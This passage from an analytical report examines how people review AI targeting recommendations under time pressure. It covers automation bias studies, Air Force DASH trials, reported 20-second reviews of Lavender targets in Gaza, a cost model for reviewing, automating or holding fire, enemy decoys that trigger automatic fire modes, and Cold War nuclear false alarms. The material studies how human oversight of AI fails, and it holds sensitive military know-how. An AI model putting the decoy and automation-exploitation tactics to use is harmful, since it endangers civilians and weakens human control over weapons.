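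TADMUS researchers also questioned whether careful comparison is the best method when time is short. Joan Johnston, James Driskell and Eduardo Salas taught one group of Navy trainees to review all the information in a fixed order, and another to go straight to the items they thought they needed. The second group made better decisions on a simulated naval task. A checklist that forces a hurried reviewer through every field could therefore do harm if it leaves too little time for the one or two facts that matter.

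### The DASH experiments

The US Air Force has compared people and software in its Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) series. Software companies build planning tools in about two weeks, and military staff work on the same problems. After the first experiment in 2025, Colonel Christopher Cannon said that machine support could "dramatically reduce decision time and improve decision quality" (Henley, 2025, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*). The Air Force reported that decisions were seven times as fast with the tools, with no more mistakes than people made without them.

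In the second experiment, staff produced three plans of attack in about 16 minutes, and the software produced ten in about eight seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) quotes Major General Robert Claude telling reporters that the software's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". The errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather. According to an official account from the U.S. Department of War (the Pentagon), the software was as accurate as people. Both descriptions can be true, because people's plans contained errors too.

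Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. At ten seconds per solution, one person would need almost 17 hours to read 6,000 of them. In practice the software would have to rank the solutions and show only a few, so the reviewer would approve the best option from a list that the software had mostly determined.

The third experiment, in September 2025, gave the strongest result. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that military staff from the United States, Canada and Britain took about 19 minutes to produce plans, and 48% of their plans were viable and tactically valid. The software took less than a minute, and 97% of the best tool's plans were valid.

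*Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (Breaking Defense, 2026) reports several reasons for caution from Colonel John Ohlund, who ran the experiment. The organisers deliberately put the staff under stress and gave them an hour to solve problems outside their normal training, after about 20 pages of reading. One participant had only two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The company behind the best tool had reformatted all the data and translated the written guidance so that its software could read them. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use.

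The published results compare how well people and machines write plans, but do not measure how well people check them. An evaluator could measure checking by putting known errors into some plans and counting how many the staff caught. The 48% figure is some cause for concern, because staff who struggled to write a valid plan for an unfamiliar problem may also struggle to recognise an invalid one. Even if 97% of plans are valid, a set of ten has about a 26% chance of containing at least one invalid plan, assuming errors are independent (1 − 0.97¹⁰).

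The tools are also changing quickly. Henley reports that the organisers watched for false outputs from large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and saw none. In May 2026 the Air Force held a larger experiment that combined several tools. Ohlund told DefenseScoop in July that the early trends again showed much faster decisions, and that analysis was continuing. The U.S. Air Force's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* describes another two-week experiment that month, with tools that recommend actions against targets. Better models will probably make fewer errors, but people are worse at finding rare ones. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed in 2005 that volunteers searching pictures missed 7% of the objects they were looking for when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when one picture in a hundred did.

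The experiments differ in who took part, whether the time limit varied, and whether participants received wrong advice from a machine:

| Experiment | Participants | Varied the time limit? | Measured responses to wrong machine advice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boussemart and colleagues | Mostly students | Yes | No |
| Rieger and Manzey | Civilians | Yes | Yes |
| Rastogi and colleagues | Civilians | Yes | Yes |
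| Ahituv and colleagues | Air force commanders | Yes | No |
| Holbrook and colleagues | Students and the public | No | Yes |
| Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues | Trainee officers | No | Yes |
| Horowitz and Kahn | The public | No | Yes |
| TADMUS display test | Navy officers | No | No |
| DASH 3 | Military staff | No | No published measure |

None of these experiments tested how serving military staff handle wrong machine advice under different time limits. The claim that hurry makes officers worse at catching a targeting system's mistakes therefore rests on results from civilians and what is known about military work.

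### Lavender and the 20-second review

The best-known account of hurried checking in war comes from Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 and its partner Local Call published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers about a system called Lavender, and The Guardian reported on the same testimony. The officers said that Lavender used surveillance data to identify men with links to Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and that at one point it listed as many as 37,000 of them.

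One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, reviewing dozens a day, and having "zero added-value as a human". +972 reported that the check often consisted of confirming that the target was a man. That would catch the system confusing a fighter with his wife, but not with another man of the same name.

The officers said the army had approved wide use of Lavender after staff checked a sample of the list and found it about 90% accurate. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 men were wrongly on it, though being listed did not mean that a strike followed. The sources did not publish the method behind the check, and a sample of the men listed can't show how many fighters the system missed.

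The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) denied the central claims. It said it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether a person is one. It described the system as a database for comparing intelligence sources, and said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and confirm that it meets the legal definition. This denial covers the system's purpose and the official rules, but it does not settle the officers' claim about what reviewers did, because reviewers may not have followed those rules.

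The 20-second figure comes from one officer's description of one stage of the war, so it is not a measured average. It is still informative because the total review time is so small. Checking sixty targets at 20 seconds each takes 20 minutes, and even at five minutes each it would take five hours. The reviewer probably had other work, but lack of time alone does not explain such short checks on men whom the army often attacked at home. Sources described pressure from superiors for more targets.

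Another officer defended the practice, saying that in wartime a junior militant did not justify much time or staff, and that the system's margin of error was acceptable. This differs from automation bias because the officers who spoke this way knew that the system made mistakes and that a short review would miss them. Training reviewers to be more sceptical would do little if their commanders had already decided to accept those mistakes.

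### Which remedies have been tested

Training has reduced some errors. Skitka, Mosier and colleagues found in 2000 that telling people about automation bias led them to follow wrong advice less often, but did not help them notice what the machine had missed. In a 2008 experiment with a simulated life-support system, Jennifer Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey let some trainees experience the machine's failures before the test. Those trainees checked its advice more thoroughly than the others, though some people in both groups still followed a wrong diagnosis. But many of the Australian trainees distrusted all the labels after seeing one mistake, and may have ignored correct ones.

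Showing a machine's uncertainty has helped people in at least one urgent task. In 2006 John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter had 30 instructor pilots fly in simulated icy conditions with an aid that identified where ice was forming. Pilots who saw the aid's confidence change from moment to moment stalled less often than pilots who had only been told its overall reliability. They were also more likely to reverse an action that was not working. The benefit depends on how well the confidence scores match the aid's actual accuracy.

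Evidence is mixed on whether it helps to ask for a person's judgement before showing them the machine's. Doing so protected Rieger and Manzey's participants from the effect of the shorter time limit. Zana Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found that this and similar steps, which force people to think before they accept advice, reduced overreliance in a task about planning healthy meals. But Holbrook's participants also answered first, and most still changed their answer when the robot disagreed. A first judgement probably helps most when the person has good evidence to base it on. Either way, it leaves a record that shows a commander how often each reviewer changes a decision to match the software.

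Skitka and colleagues found that two-person crews made about as many automation errors as people working alone, so a second reviewer may add little protection. In another of their experiments, holding people accountable for the accuracy of their decisions reduced errors. Neerincx and colleagues propose other measures, including work plans that reserve time for human intervention and software that prompts operators to question its output, but they do not measure the effects.

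None of these experiments tested a limit on approvals per hour. The case for one rests on the evidence that more time helps people reject wrong advice. A limit of 12 an hour would give a reviewer up to five minutes for each target, though the reviewer might not use all of it. A limit that is too low could also delay a strike on a launcher that is about to fire, so a limit would suit planned targets better than urgent ones.

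Commanders could find a suitable limit on how many targets reviewers check per hour by copying a method from airport security. Airport scanners sometimes add a picture of a weapon to the X-ray image of an ordinary bag to test whether the screener notices. In an exercise, staff could add known civilian buildings to a list of proposed targets and count how many the reviewers reject at 12, 30 and 60 targets an hour. Adding these buildings would also make errors more common, which should help reviewers find the real ones.

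## A calculation for when to require approval, automate or hold fire

A commander could measure how many mistakes reviewers catch by including known civilian buildings among the targets they check. To decide whether the review is worth having, the commander also needs to know how often the software is wrong and how much harm a delay or a mistaken strike would do. Engineers have developed ways to weigh these factors in cockpits, cars and control rooms, and much of that work applies to weapons.

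### Choosing between a person and a machine

The basic method is to multiply the harm from each possible error by its probability, add up the results for each option, and choose the option with the lowest total. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) uses this method to decide whether a person or a machine should detect a failure. The comparison requires each one's rates of missed failures and false alarms, the probability of a failure, and the harms and benefits of wrong and right decisions.

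In air defence, the "failure" is an incoming missile. Suppose an operator misses 10% of missiles and mistakes 1% of aircraft for missiles, while the software misses 1% of missiles and mistakes 5% of aircraft. If *q* is the share of radar tracks that are missiles, and both errors are equally costly, the expected costs are:

Operator: 0.10*q* + 0.01(1 − *q*)

Software: 0.01*q* + 0.05(1 − *q*)

The software and the operator do equally well when *q*, the share of tracks that are missiles, is about 0.31. The software does better above that level and the operator does better below it. Over Iraq in 2003, friendly aircraft vastly outnumbered enemy missiles, so *q* was far below 0.31.

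This comparison treats the person and the machine as alternatives, but in most targeting the machine proposes and the person reviews, and the review takes time.

### Who should decide when seconds remain

Toshiyuki Inagaki, an engineer at the University of Tsukuba in Japan, studied how the answer changes as time runs out. Inagaki's *Adaptive Automation* (2003) describes an airliner whose engine fails during take-off. The pilot should brake if the plane is below a speed called V1, but if it is above V1, the pilot should take off and then make an emergency landing. Near V1 the pilot has one or two seconds to notice the alert, interpret it, decide, and start to brake. The alert may be false, and a burst tyre or a bird strike can produce similar symptoms.

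Inagaki calculated the expected loss after an alert and proved that neither the pilot nor the computer should always have the final decision. Well below V1, the pilot should decide. Just before V1, the computer should decide if the pilot might hesitate. Between those speeds, who should decide depends on the situation. A display that reads "Go" or "Abort" instead of "Engine failure" spares the pilot a step of interpretation, but in experiments this change alone did not make decisions as accurate as shifting authority did.

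For a ship's crew, the missile's distance matters much as the airliner's speed does. The crew could approve each shot while missiles are far away and let the system fire by itself once they are close. But an officer may be too busy to turn on the automatic mode when it is most needed. Inagaki cites experiments in which switching modes by computer worked better than leaving it to a person when the workload changed suddenly, and in which tired people were less likely to turn on automation that would have helped them. Switching back and forth too often also made people perform worse. A commander can avoid some of these problems by setting a rule in advance, such as automatic fire when four or more missiles are within 15 km.

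Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, compared a car that warns an inattentive driver with one that brakes by itself. A warning prevents an accident only if the computer detects the danger, the computer detects that the driver isn't braking, and the driver then reacts in time. Automatic braking doesn't depend on the driver's reaction. If the probabilities of these three steps are 0.95, 0.99 and 0.70, the warning prevents about 66% of accidents and automatic braking about 94%. Both systems produce false alarms equally often, but needless braking does more harm than a needless warning because the car behind may not stop in time.

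The computer can reduce its false alarms by collecting data for longer before it acts, but a driver who depends on its warning then has less time to react. The supervisor of an on-the-loop weapon has the same problem, because software that takes longer to check a target leaves less time to stop the shot. Inagaki and Sheridan also doubt that it is wise to blame a person who had full authority but almost no time to use it.

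Drivers in a simulator readily accepted automatic braking but were less willing to accept a system that blocked them from changing lanes. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people resist a machine that stops them from doing something they want to do. One compromise was a steering wheel that stiffened but could still be turned with more force. Targeting software could similarly require a second signature for a strike on a building with an old record, instead of blocking the strike.

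### The cost of reading one more item

More information cannot make an ideal decision-maker's choices worse on average unless reading it delays them. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Matthew Barry of NASA dealt with this problem at the Mission Control Center in Houston, where engineers monitored the Space Shuttle's engines on crowded screens. If an engine developed a fault while firing, letting it run could destroy the Shuttle, but shutting it down too early could force the crew to ditch in the ocean.

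Horvitz and Barry (1995), in *Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making*, defined the value of showing an engineer one more item of information. The computer works out which action would look best to the engineer with the item and which would look best without it. It then evaluates both actions using all the data it has, and the difference is the item's value. If the item would not change the action, its value is zero. The net value also accounts for the time the engineer needs to read the item, so it can be negative.

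Suppose an officer has two minutes to decide whether to approve a strike on a building. Looking at a third photograph of the roof wastes time if the officer would approve the strike whatever it showed. Reading the date of the last check on who uses the building takes a second and could lead the officer to refuse.

### An illustrative model

A small model can combine these ideas. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented to show how the quantities interact.

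| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *p* | Chance that the recommendation is wrong |
| *c* | Share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer catches |
| *r* | Share of right recommendations that the reviewer wrongly rejects |
| *d* | Chance that the delay loses a valid target |
| *V* | Value of a right action |
| *W* | Harm of a wrong action |

The three options are worth, on average:

Acting without review: (1 − *p*)*V* − *pW*

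Acting after review: (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)(1 − *d*)*V* − *p*(1 − *c*)*W*

Holding fire: 0

Review reduces the harm, because the reviewer catches some wrong recommendations. It also reduces the benefit, because the reviewer rejects some right ones and some valid targets escape. It is therefore better than acting without review when the harm it prevents is greater than the value it loses:

*pcW* > (1 − *p*)*V*[1 − (1 − *r*)(1 − *d*)]

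The model counts the reviewer's time only when delay loses a target. It also assumes that a wrong target never disappears during the review, which slightly overstates the harm that remains.

In all three cases below, *V* is 1 and *r* is 0.05:

| Case | *p* | *c* | *d* | *W* | Without review | After review | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned strike | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.01 | 20 | −0.05 | 0.49 | Review |
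| Same strike, reviewer sees the same outdated data | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 20 | −0.05 | −0.09 | Hold fire |
| Incoming missile | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.94 | 0.43 | Automate |

In the first case, a wrong strike does 20 times as much harm as a right one does good. The software is right 95% of the time, but acting on its advice without review would still do slightly more harm than good. A reviewer who catches 60% of the mistakes makes the strike worthwhile, though a catch rate of 11% would be enough.

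In the second case, the officer follows the same procedure and may work just as hard, but sees only the record that misled the software, and so catches only 2% of the mistakes. Review gives a worse result than acting without it, because the officer catches almost no mistakes and still rejects some valid targets. Neither result is above zero, so the best choice is to hold fire until someone has newer information.

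For the missile, review prevents very little harm (0.004) and loses much more value (0.51), mostly because half the missiles get through while someone decides. Even a perfect reviewer would not make up for that delay. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which is about software built and tested by AI, similarly proposes that when a decision leaves less time than a competent reviewer needs, people should authorise the action in advance, within fixed limits, instead of queuing it for approval.

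In *The Triage Trap*, Eli Talbert (2026), a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, makes nearly the same distinction without a formula. Talbert accepts that some safeguards must be relaxed to counter missiles and swarms, but wants deliberate strikes to stay slow enough for a commander to use judgement.

### Holding fire as a third option

Choosing only between approving a strike now and letting software carry it out leaves out the best option in the second case. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Horvitz later described a similar three-way choice in an email program called LookOut. For each message, the program estimated the probability that the user wanted to arrange a meeting. It then opened the calendar, asked the user, or did nothing, depending on where that probability fell relative to two thresholds.

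For the planned strike, if the other numbers stay the same, acting without review is best only when *p* is below about 0.5%. Review is best from there up to about 10.5%, and holding fire is best above that. For the missile, review is never best. Automatic fire is best until *p* reaches 33%, and holding fire is best above that.

Holding fire doesn't have to mean giving up the target. Suppose that in the second case a new satellite image would raise the reviewer's catch rate from 2% to 60%, but the target might leave before the image arrives. A reviewed strike with the new image is worth:

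0.95 × 0.95 × (1 − *d*) − 0.05 × 0.4 × 20 = 0.9025(1 − *d*) − 0.4

This is above zero as long as *d* is less than about 0.56, so the commander should wait for the image even if there is a 50% chance of losing the target. A building can't leave, so waiting carries very little risk unless the people or equipment inside might leave. The image would not be worth waiting for if it only showed the same roof from another angle, because it would not help the reviewer catch mistakes.

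Officers can choose to wait only if they think of it. Talbert warns that software can filter out alternatives before a commander sees them, leaving one "best" target to approve. Training against automation bias would not solve this, because even a sceptical reviewer can't weigh options the software never shows. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* similarly argues that these systems structure a decision before the person takes part in it. Talbert wants doctrine to state when software must show competing explanations, other targets or its uncertainty. Doctrine could also require every strike proposal to list "wait for new information" as an option, with an estimate of how long the target will stay.

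Talbert also proposes that rejecting a target should take no more clicks than approving it, and that the person who authorises a strike should first write one sentence on why the target meets the criteria at that moment. An officer who has only an old database entry would find it hard to explain why the target meets them now. Talbert acknowledges that such steps can become a ritual and may be impractical when a defence has only seconds to respond.

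### What the reviewer has to add

The first two cases differ only in *c*, which depends on whether the reviewer has anything to add. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, offer a way to measure this. Let R be the best average result that an ideal decision-maker could achieve with given information. The most that a person's judgement can add to the AI's output is:

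R(AI output and human judgement) − R(AI output)

This measure is close to zero if the person's judgement contains nothing useful or only repeats what the AI has already used. An officer who reads the same database entry as the software adds almost nothing, while one who has just spoken to a patrol near the building may add a great deal. The measure is an upper limit because an officer may have useful information and fail to use it.

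People can also help because they make different mistakes from the machine. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses, in which groups of people and AI models did better than either alone because their errors partly cancelled out. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's broader review, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), found the opposite on average, but MIT Sloan reports that combinations were more likely to succeed in tasks where people outperformed the AI. A military reviewer is therefore most likely to help on questions that the software handles poorly, such as why people are gathering at a building.

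Reviewers also need to know which information the machine lacked. *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (2022) notes that people often don't know which information an algorithm has. An officer may not search for nearby schools, assuming that the software has already done so. A list of the software's sources, with the date of each, would let the officer look for whatever is missing.

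### When the numbers are guesses

The best option often stays the same even when the guesses behind it are wrong. This matters because nobody knows these quantities exactly, and critics can fairly object that a formula makes guesses look more precise than they are. Review remains best for the planned strike at any *W* between about 2 and 45, as does automatic fire for the missile at any *W* up to 49. Two officers could therefore disagree greatly about the harm of a mistake and still choose the same procedure.

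Staff can estimate some of the inputs: *p* from audits of past recommendations, *c* from tests with planted errors, and *d* from records of how often targets moved during a review. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* warns that an operator who never overrides a machine known to make mistakes is not really reviewing it. These measurements go out of date. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that overseeing a machine weakens the abilities that oversight requires, so a catch rate measured during training may overstate how many errors an operator catches after months of routine approvals.

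*V* and *W* are value judgements that can't be determined by testing. Commanders already make such judgements, often without stating them. If a rule allows unreviewed strikes whenever the software is at least 95% reliable, it implies that a wrong strike does at most 19 times as much harm as a right one does good (0.95 ÷ 0.05). Horvitz points out that people can set the threshold probabilities directly, without the calculation, but any threshold still implies a judgement about how the harm compares with the good. Working out the implied ratio gives commanders and lawyers a specific figure to dispute.

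### Mistakes that come in batches

The model covers a single decision, but a campaign may involve thousands. With *p* at 5%, a list of 1,000 targets contains about 50 wrong ones. A reviewer who catches 60% of them leaves about 20, and a government might be unable to defend that many mistaken strikes even if it could defend one. The harm may also grow faster than the number of mistakes, for example if each mistaken strike drives more people to join the enemy than the last one did.

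The mistakes may also share a cause. Suppose a list is normally free of errors, but there is a 10% chance that a faulty data update has made half its entries wrong. The average error rate is still 5%, so the formula gives the same 0.49 for a reviewed strike. But on a bad list, each reviewed recommendation is worth −3.5 on average, and the reviewers let through 200 wrong targets for every 1,000 recommendations.

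Review can also reveal that the whole list is bad, a benefit the formula leaves out. Reviewers reject 5% of the targets on a good list, all by mistake, and about 33% on a bad one. A commander who watched that figure could stop the strikes after the first few dozen reviews. There would be no such signal if the software acted without review, or if reviewers saw the same faulty data and so rejected only about 4% of the bad list. A commander can therefore have good reason to keep reviewing a sample of targets even where the formula favours acting without review.

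### Manufactured urgency

An enemy can also manipulate the inputs. Defense One reports that Chinese companies sell inflatable decoy radar vehicles with remote-controlled moving parts, as well as equipment that generates false signals. These are partly meant to make an opponent's AI waste time and limited computing power. The U.S. Army's *Like Moths to a False Flame* also recommends decoys and imitation signals to disrupt an enemy's targeting. Talbert cites public accounts of Chinese exercises in the Gobi Desert in which decoys drew one side's strikes away from real weapons, and that side lost about half its force. Talbert cautions that the details are limited.

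False signals can make a target seem about to escape. This raises the apparent *d*, which makes review look less useful but doesn't improve the case for acting without it. If *d* rises to 0.6 in the planned strike, a reviewed strike is worth −0.04 and an unreviewed one is still worth −0.05, so the best choice is to hold fire. Having less time is therefore no reason to skip review when the strike wouldn't be worth making without it.

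A decoy launcher that appears ready to fire at a city is more dangerous, because it also raises the apparent value of a strike. If staff believe that *V* is 5 and that a review has a 50% chance of losing the target, an unreviewed strike appears to be worth 3.75 and a reviewed one 1.86. But such decoys make the software less reliable while making staff feel hurried. If the enemy has placed them among civilians, so that 30% of recommendations to strike such launchers are wrong, the unreviewed strike is actually worth −2.5 and the reviewed one −0.7.

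An enemy can also exploit automatic modes. If a defence switches to automatic fire when four missiles approach, an enemy who learns the rule can send four cheap drones to trigger it, perhaps when friendly aircraft are nearby. An article in The Forge, an Australian defence publication, warns that false radar signals and corrupted data can cause escalation that neither side intended.

Staff can respond by requiring separate evidence of urgency. Before they shorten a review, they could ask which sensor shows that the launcher is about to fire, and whether a different kind of sensor shows the same thing. This check also takes time, and an enemy can exploit caution too. If decoys lead a commander to hold fire every time, the real launchers survive. The model cannot solve this problem, because the answer depends on how many of the launchers are real.

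### Where the calculation stops helping

Some people hold that a machine should never decide to kill a person, however few mistakes it makes. Van Diggelen and colleagues reflect this view when they define meaningful human control as people making all the moral decisions. Raising *W* does not capture the view, because a large enough *V* would still outweigh it. People who hold it can instead rule out acting without review whenever the target is a person, and compare only review and holding fire. They would still need to know whether the reviewer can catch mistakes. Van Diggelen and colleagues warn that a person who is given a decision without enough time or information becomes a scapegoat for bad design.

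Nuclear war raises a different problem. The model gives holding fire a value of 0, although a ship that holds fire may sink. For the ship, 0 is only the point from which the other values are measured. If failing to act on a true warning does harm *L*, adding *L* to *V* and keeping holding fire at 0 leaves the ranking of the three options unchanged, so the missile's *V* can be read as already including the value of the ship saved.

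The same adjustment is possible for a nuclear warning, but it doesn't help much. A country that waits may lose its missiles or the leaders who could order a reply, but firing on a false alarm starts a nuclear war. Both losses are so large, and the probability of a false alarm during a crisis is so uncertain, that a small change in any estimate can reverse the answer. An average over many decisions is also a poor guide to a decision that a leader may make only once.

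## Nuclear warning: minutes to decide on uncertain signals

A leader who receives a nuclear warning has little time and uncertain information, and nobody can call back a ballistic missile after launch. The best evidence of how people handle such warnings comes from a few Cold War false alarms, when officers had minutes to decide whether the attack shown on their screens was real.

### From launch to impact

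A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States. One fired from a submarine near the coast can arrive in less than half that time. The defender can't use the whole flight to decide. An infrared satellite can detect a missile's hot exhaust soon after launch, but a ground radar detects the missile only after it rises above the horizon.

The American warning times below come from the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents with commentary. The Soviet ones come from *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000).

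| Sensors | Type of attack | Minutes of warning |
|---|---|---|
| US radars, early 1960s | Land-based missiles | About 15 |
| US satellites, from about 1970 | Land-based missiles | 25 to 30 |
| US coastal warning system, late 1960s | Submarine missiles | 3 to 7 |
| Soviet radars | US missiles | Up to 15 |
| Soviet satellites, early 1980s | US land-based missiles | About 30 |

A president gets only part of the warning time. Robert Gates, a White House aide who later headed the CIA, recalled that a president had three to seven minutes to order retaliation. In a 1979 false alarm, officers needed almost six minutes to establish that no attack was under way. If satellites give 25 minutes of warning, a six-minute assessment and a seven-minute decision leave 12 minutes for staff to reach the president, explain the options and send the order, and for the missiles to leave their silos.

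The same six-minute assessment could use up all the time available if the missile came from a submarine. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* describes a false report that a submarine off Oregon had launched a missile. William Odom, a White House military aide, said afterwards that the report had made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes".

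### Why there is a deadline

Launch on warning means firing nuclear missiles after sensors report an attack and before any warhead has landed. An enemy knows where the missile silos are and can aim at them, so a president who wants to use the missiles inside must give the order before the enemy's warheads arrive. This deadline doesn't apply to submarines at sea, which are hard to find and could still fire days later.

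American planners call their version "launch under attack", and it became part of US war plans in the late 1970s. Bruce Blair, a scholar of nuclear command and former missile launch officer, argued that it weakened an earlier safeguard, under which officials would first confirm that an attack was in progress or had already happened. Launch under attack is an option that the president can decline.

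The Soviet Union mostly planned to absorb an attack and retaliate with whatever survived. In the 1980s it began preparing to fire during an attack, but it still intended to wait for nuclear explosions on its territory.

### The American alarms of 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the US-Canadian command that collects missile warnings, showed a mass Soviet attack that included more than 200 submarine missiles. A simulated attack used for testing had entered the live system. *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979) told President Carter that the satellites and radars were working normally and had detected nothing. The Pentagon and Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, received some sensor data directly. Officers there noticed within a minute that this data conflicted with the attack shown on the screens.

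Ten fighters took off, and so did the president's airborne command post, without the president aboard. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015) adds that missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their planes. But Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that nobody had ordered a higher alert for any nuclear forces. Brown had access to the records, but he also had a reason to reassure the president.

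Gates recounts that Odom woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, at 3 a.m. to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling Carter when Odom called again to say that other warning systems showed no launches. Gates dates this to November 1979, but Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, a Washington research and advocacy group, dates the call to 3 June 1980.

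A computer chip that cost less than 50 cents caused the June alarm. NORAD constantly sent messages to other headquarters to check that the lines worked. The messages normally reported zero missiles, but the chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, reconstructs the night's events in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023).

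At 2.25 a.m. a screen at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine missiles, and 18 seconds later it showed 200. By one account, staff phoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. At 2.27 they ordered bomber crews to start their engines anyway. The screen cleared and the crews shut the engines down, but at 2.31 the screen showed 2,020 land-based missiles. The Pentagon's screen showed 200 submarine missiles at 2.37 and, soon afterwards, 220 land-based missiles that had supposedly already landed.

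A Senate report found that every command post was already convinced the data was wrong when the Pentagon's duty officer moved the discussion up to a more senior conference at 2.49. This triggered further precautions, and an airborne command post took off in the Pacific. The alarm lasted 33 minutes, slightly longer than a land-based missile's flight.

Three days later, the false missile warnings reappeared while NORAD was running its computers in the same configuration to find the fault. Strategic Air Command again ordered crews to start their engines. It kept its alert going for 13 minutes after the officers on the conference call had agreed there was no attack and ended the call.

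### The Soviet alarm of 1983

On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of a bunker near Moscow that checked warnings from a new satellite system. The computer reported one American launch, then four more, and rated the alert's reliability as "highest". Forden and colleagues think the satellite had detected sunlight reflecting off high clouds above a missile base in Montana.

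Petrov believed that the United States would start a nuclear war with a massive attack, not five missiles. He also told the BBC, in *Stanislav Petrov*, that the alert had passed 28 or 29 checks with suspicious ease and that radar operators had seen no missiles. If they were using ground radars, their report was weak evidence at first, because those radars couldn't detect an American missile until about 15 minutes into its flight. Petrov put the odds that the alert was real at 50-50. The rules required him to rely on the computer, but he phoned army headquarters to report a malfunction, then waited 23 minutes to find out whether he was right.

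The danger was probably smaller than the BBC suggests when it says that Petrov may have saved the world and that Soviet protocol was to retaliate. At least three levels of command above him could each have recognised the error, and Soviet leaders planned to wait for nuclear explosions before retaliating. If Petrov had not judged the alarm false, the worst outcome would probably have been a preliminary order preparing Soviet forces to fire. That could still have alarmed Washington if American sensors had detected the preparations.

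The Soviet Union later stationed another satellite in a different orbit, so that it could see the American missile fields from two angles. Sunlight was very unlikely to cause false alarms from both satellites at once.

### What stopped escalation

In each case, people doubted the warning because they could compare it with something else. The Americans had data directly from the sensors, and Petrov had a firm idea of what a real attack would look like. Petrov's reasoning would have failed in 1979, when the display showed every sign of an all-out attack, according to *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015). An officer with only that display would have had little reason to reject the warning.

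The false alarms of June 1980 are poor evidence that a person's presence is a sufficient safeguard. Podvig concludes that having a human in the loop "does not really guarantee anything", because staff gave great weight to a faulty screen even though the sensors showed no attack. Their checklists had no option for distrusting the machine. But the steps they took could be reversed, since crews can shut down engines and aircraft can land, so staff may have followed the checklists more readily than they would have followed an instruction to launch.

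Brown assured Carter that human safeguards meant there was "no chance that any irretrievable actions would be taken". The political scientist Scott Sagan was less confident, arguing that officials might have reacted more strongly if a Soviet missile test had happened at the same moment, or if relations with Moscow had been worse.

The chance that an alarm is real depends on the political situation, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose serious false alarms happen three times a year, or 0.058 times a week on average. If the chance of a real attack in a quiet week is 1 in 100,000, an alarm that week has about a 0.02% chance of being real. In a crisis with a 10% chance of attack that week, the same alarm has a 63% chance of being real.

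If the satellites show nothing, and they would miss an attack of this size only once in 1,000 times, the chance that the alarm is real falls to about 0.2%, even in the crisis. This calculation holds only if the satellites and the display don't share the same fault.

### Promises of human control

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). The exceptions are Israel and North Korea.

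In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to start or end nuclear use. Britain promised the same year to maintain human political control of its nuclear weapons at all times. Also in 2022, the United States, Britain and France issued a joint statement worded much like the American promise. In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi of China affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. These are all political commitments that a later government could abandon, and none provides for inspections.

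The US defence authorisation act for 2025 states as policy that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires positive human action. A separate bill, introduced in 2023, would have barred federal spending on autonomous nuclear launches without meaningful human control, but it expired in January 2025 without becoming law.

The UN General Assembly used broader language in *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), a resolution adopted on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The Assembly demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. All the nuclear weapon states opposed the resolution or abstained, according to RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore. The resolution is not legally binding.

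Some of these governments had already promised human control. They may have voted this way because the resolution covers warning and communications systems as well as the decision to fire. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* links the American vote to the Trump administration's opposition to global governance of AI. In December 2026 the 75 countries committed to abolishing nuclear weapons again asked nuclear-armed states to ensure human control, according to WSB Radio's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026).

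### AI in warning and advice

A president could keep the Biden-Xi promise while relying on AI to identify an attack, estimate how certain it is and rank the possible responses. The American, British and French wording also covers actions that inform the decision, but it doesn't specify whether the people involved need separate evidence or enough time to examine it.

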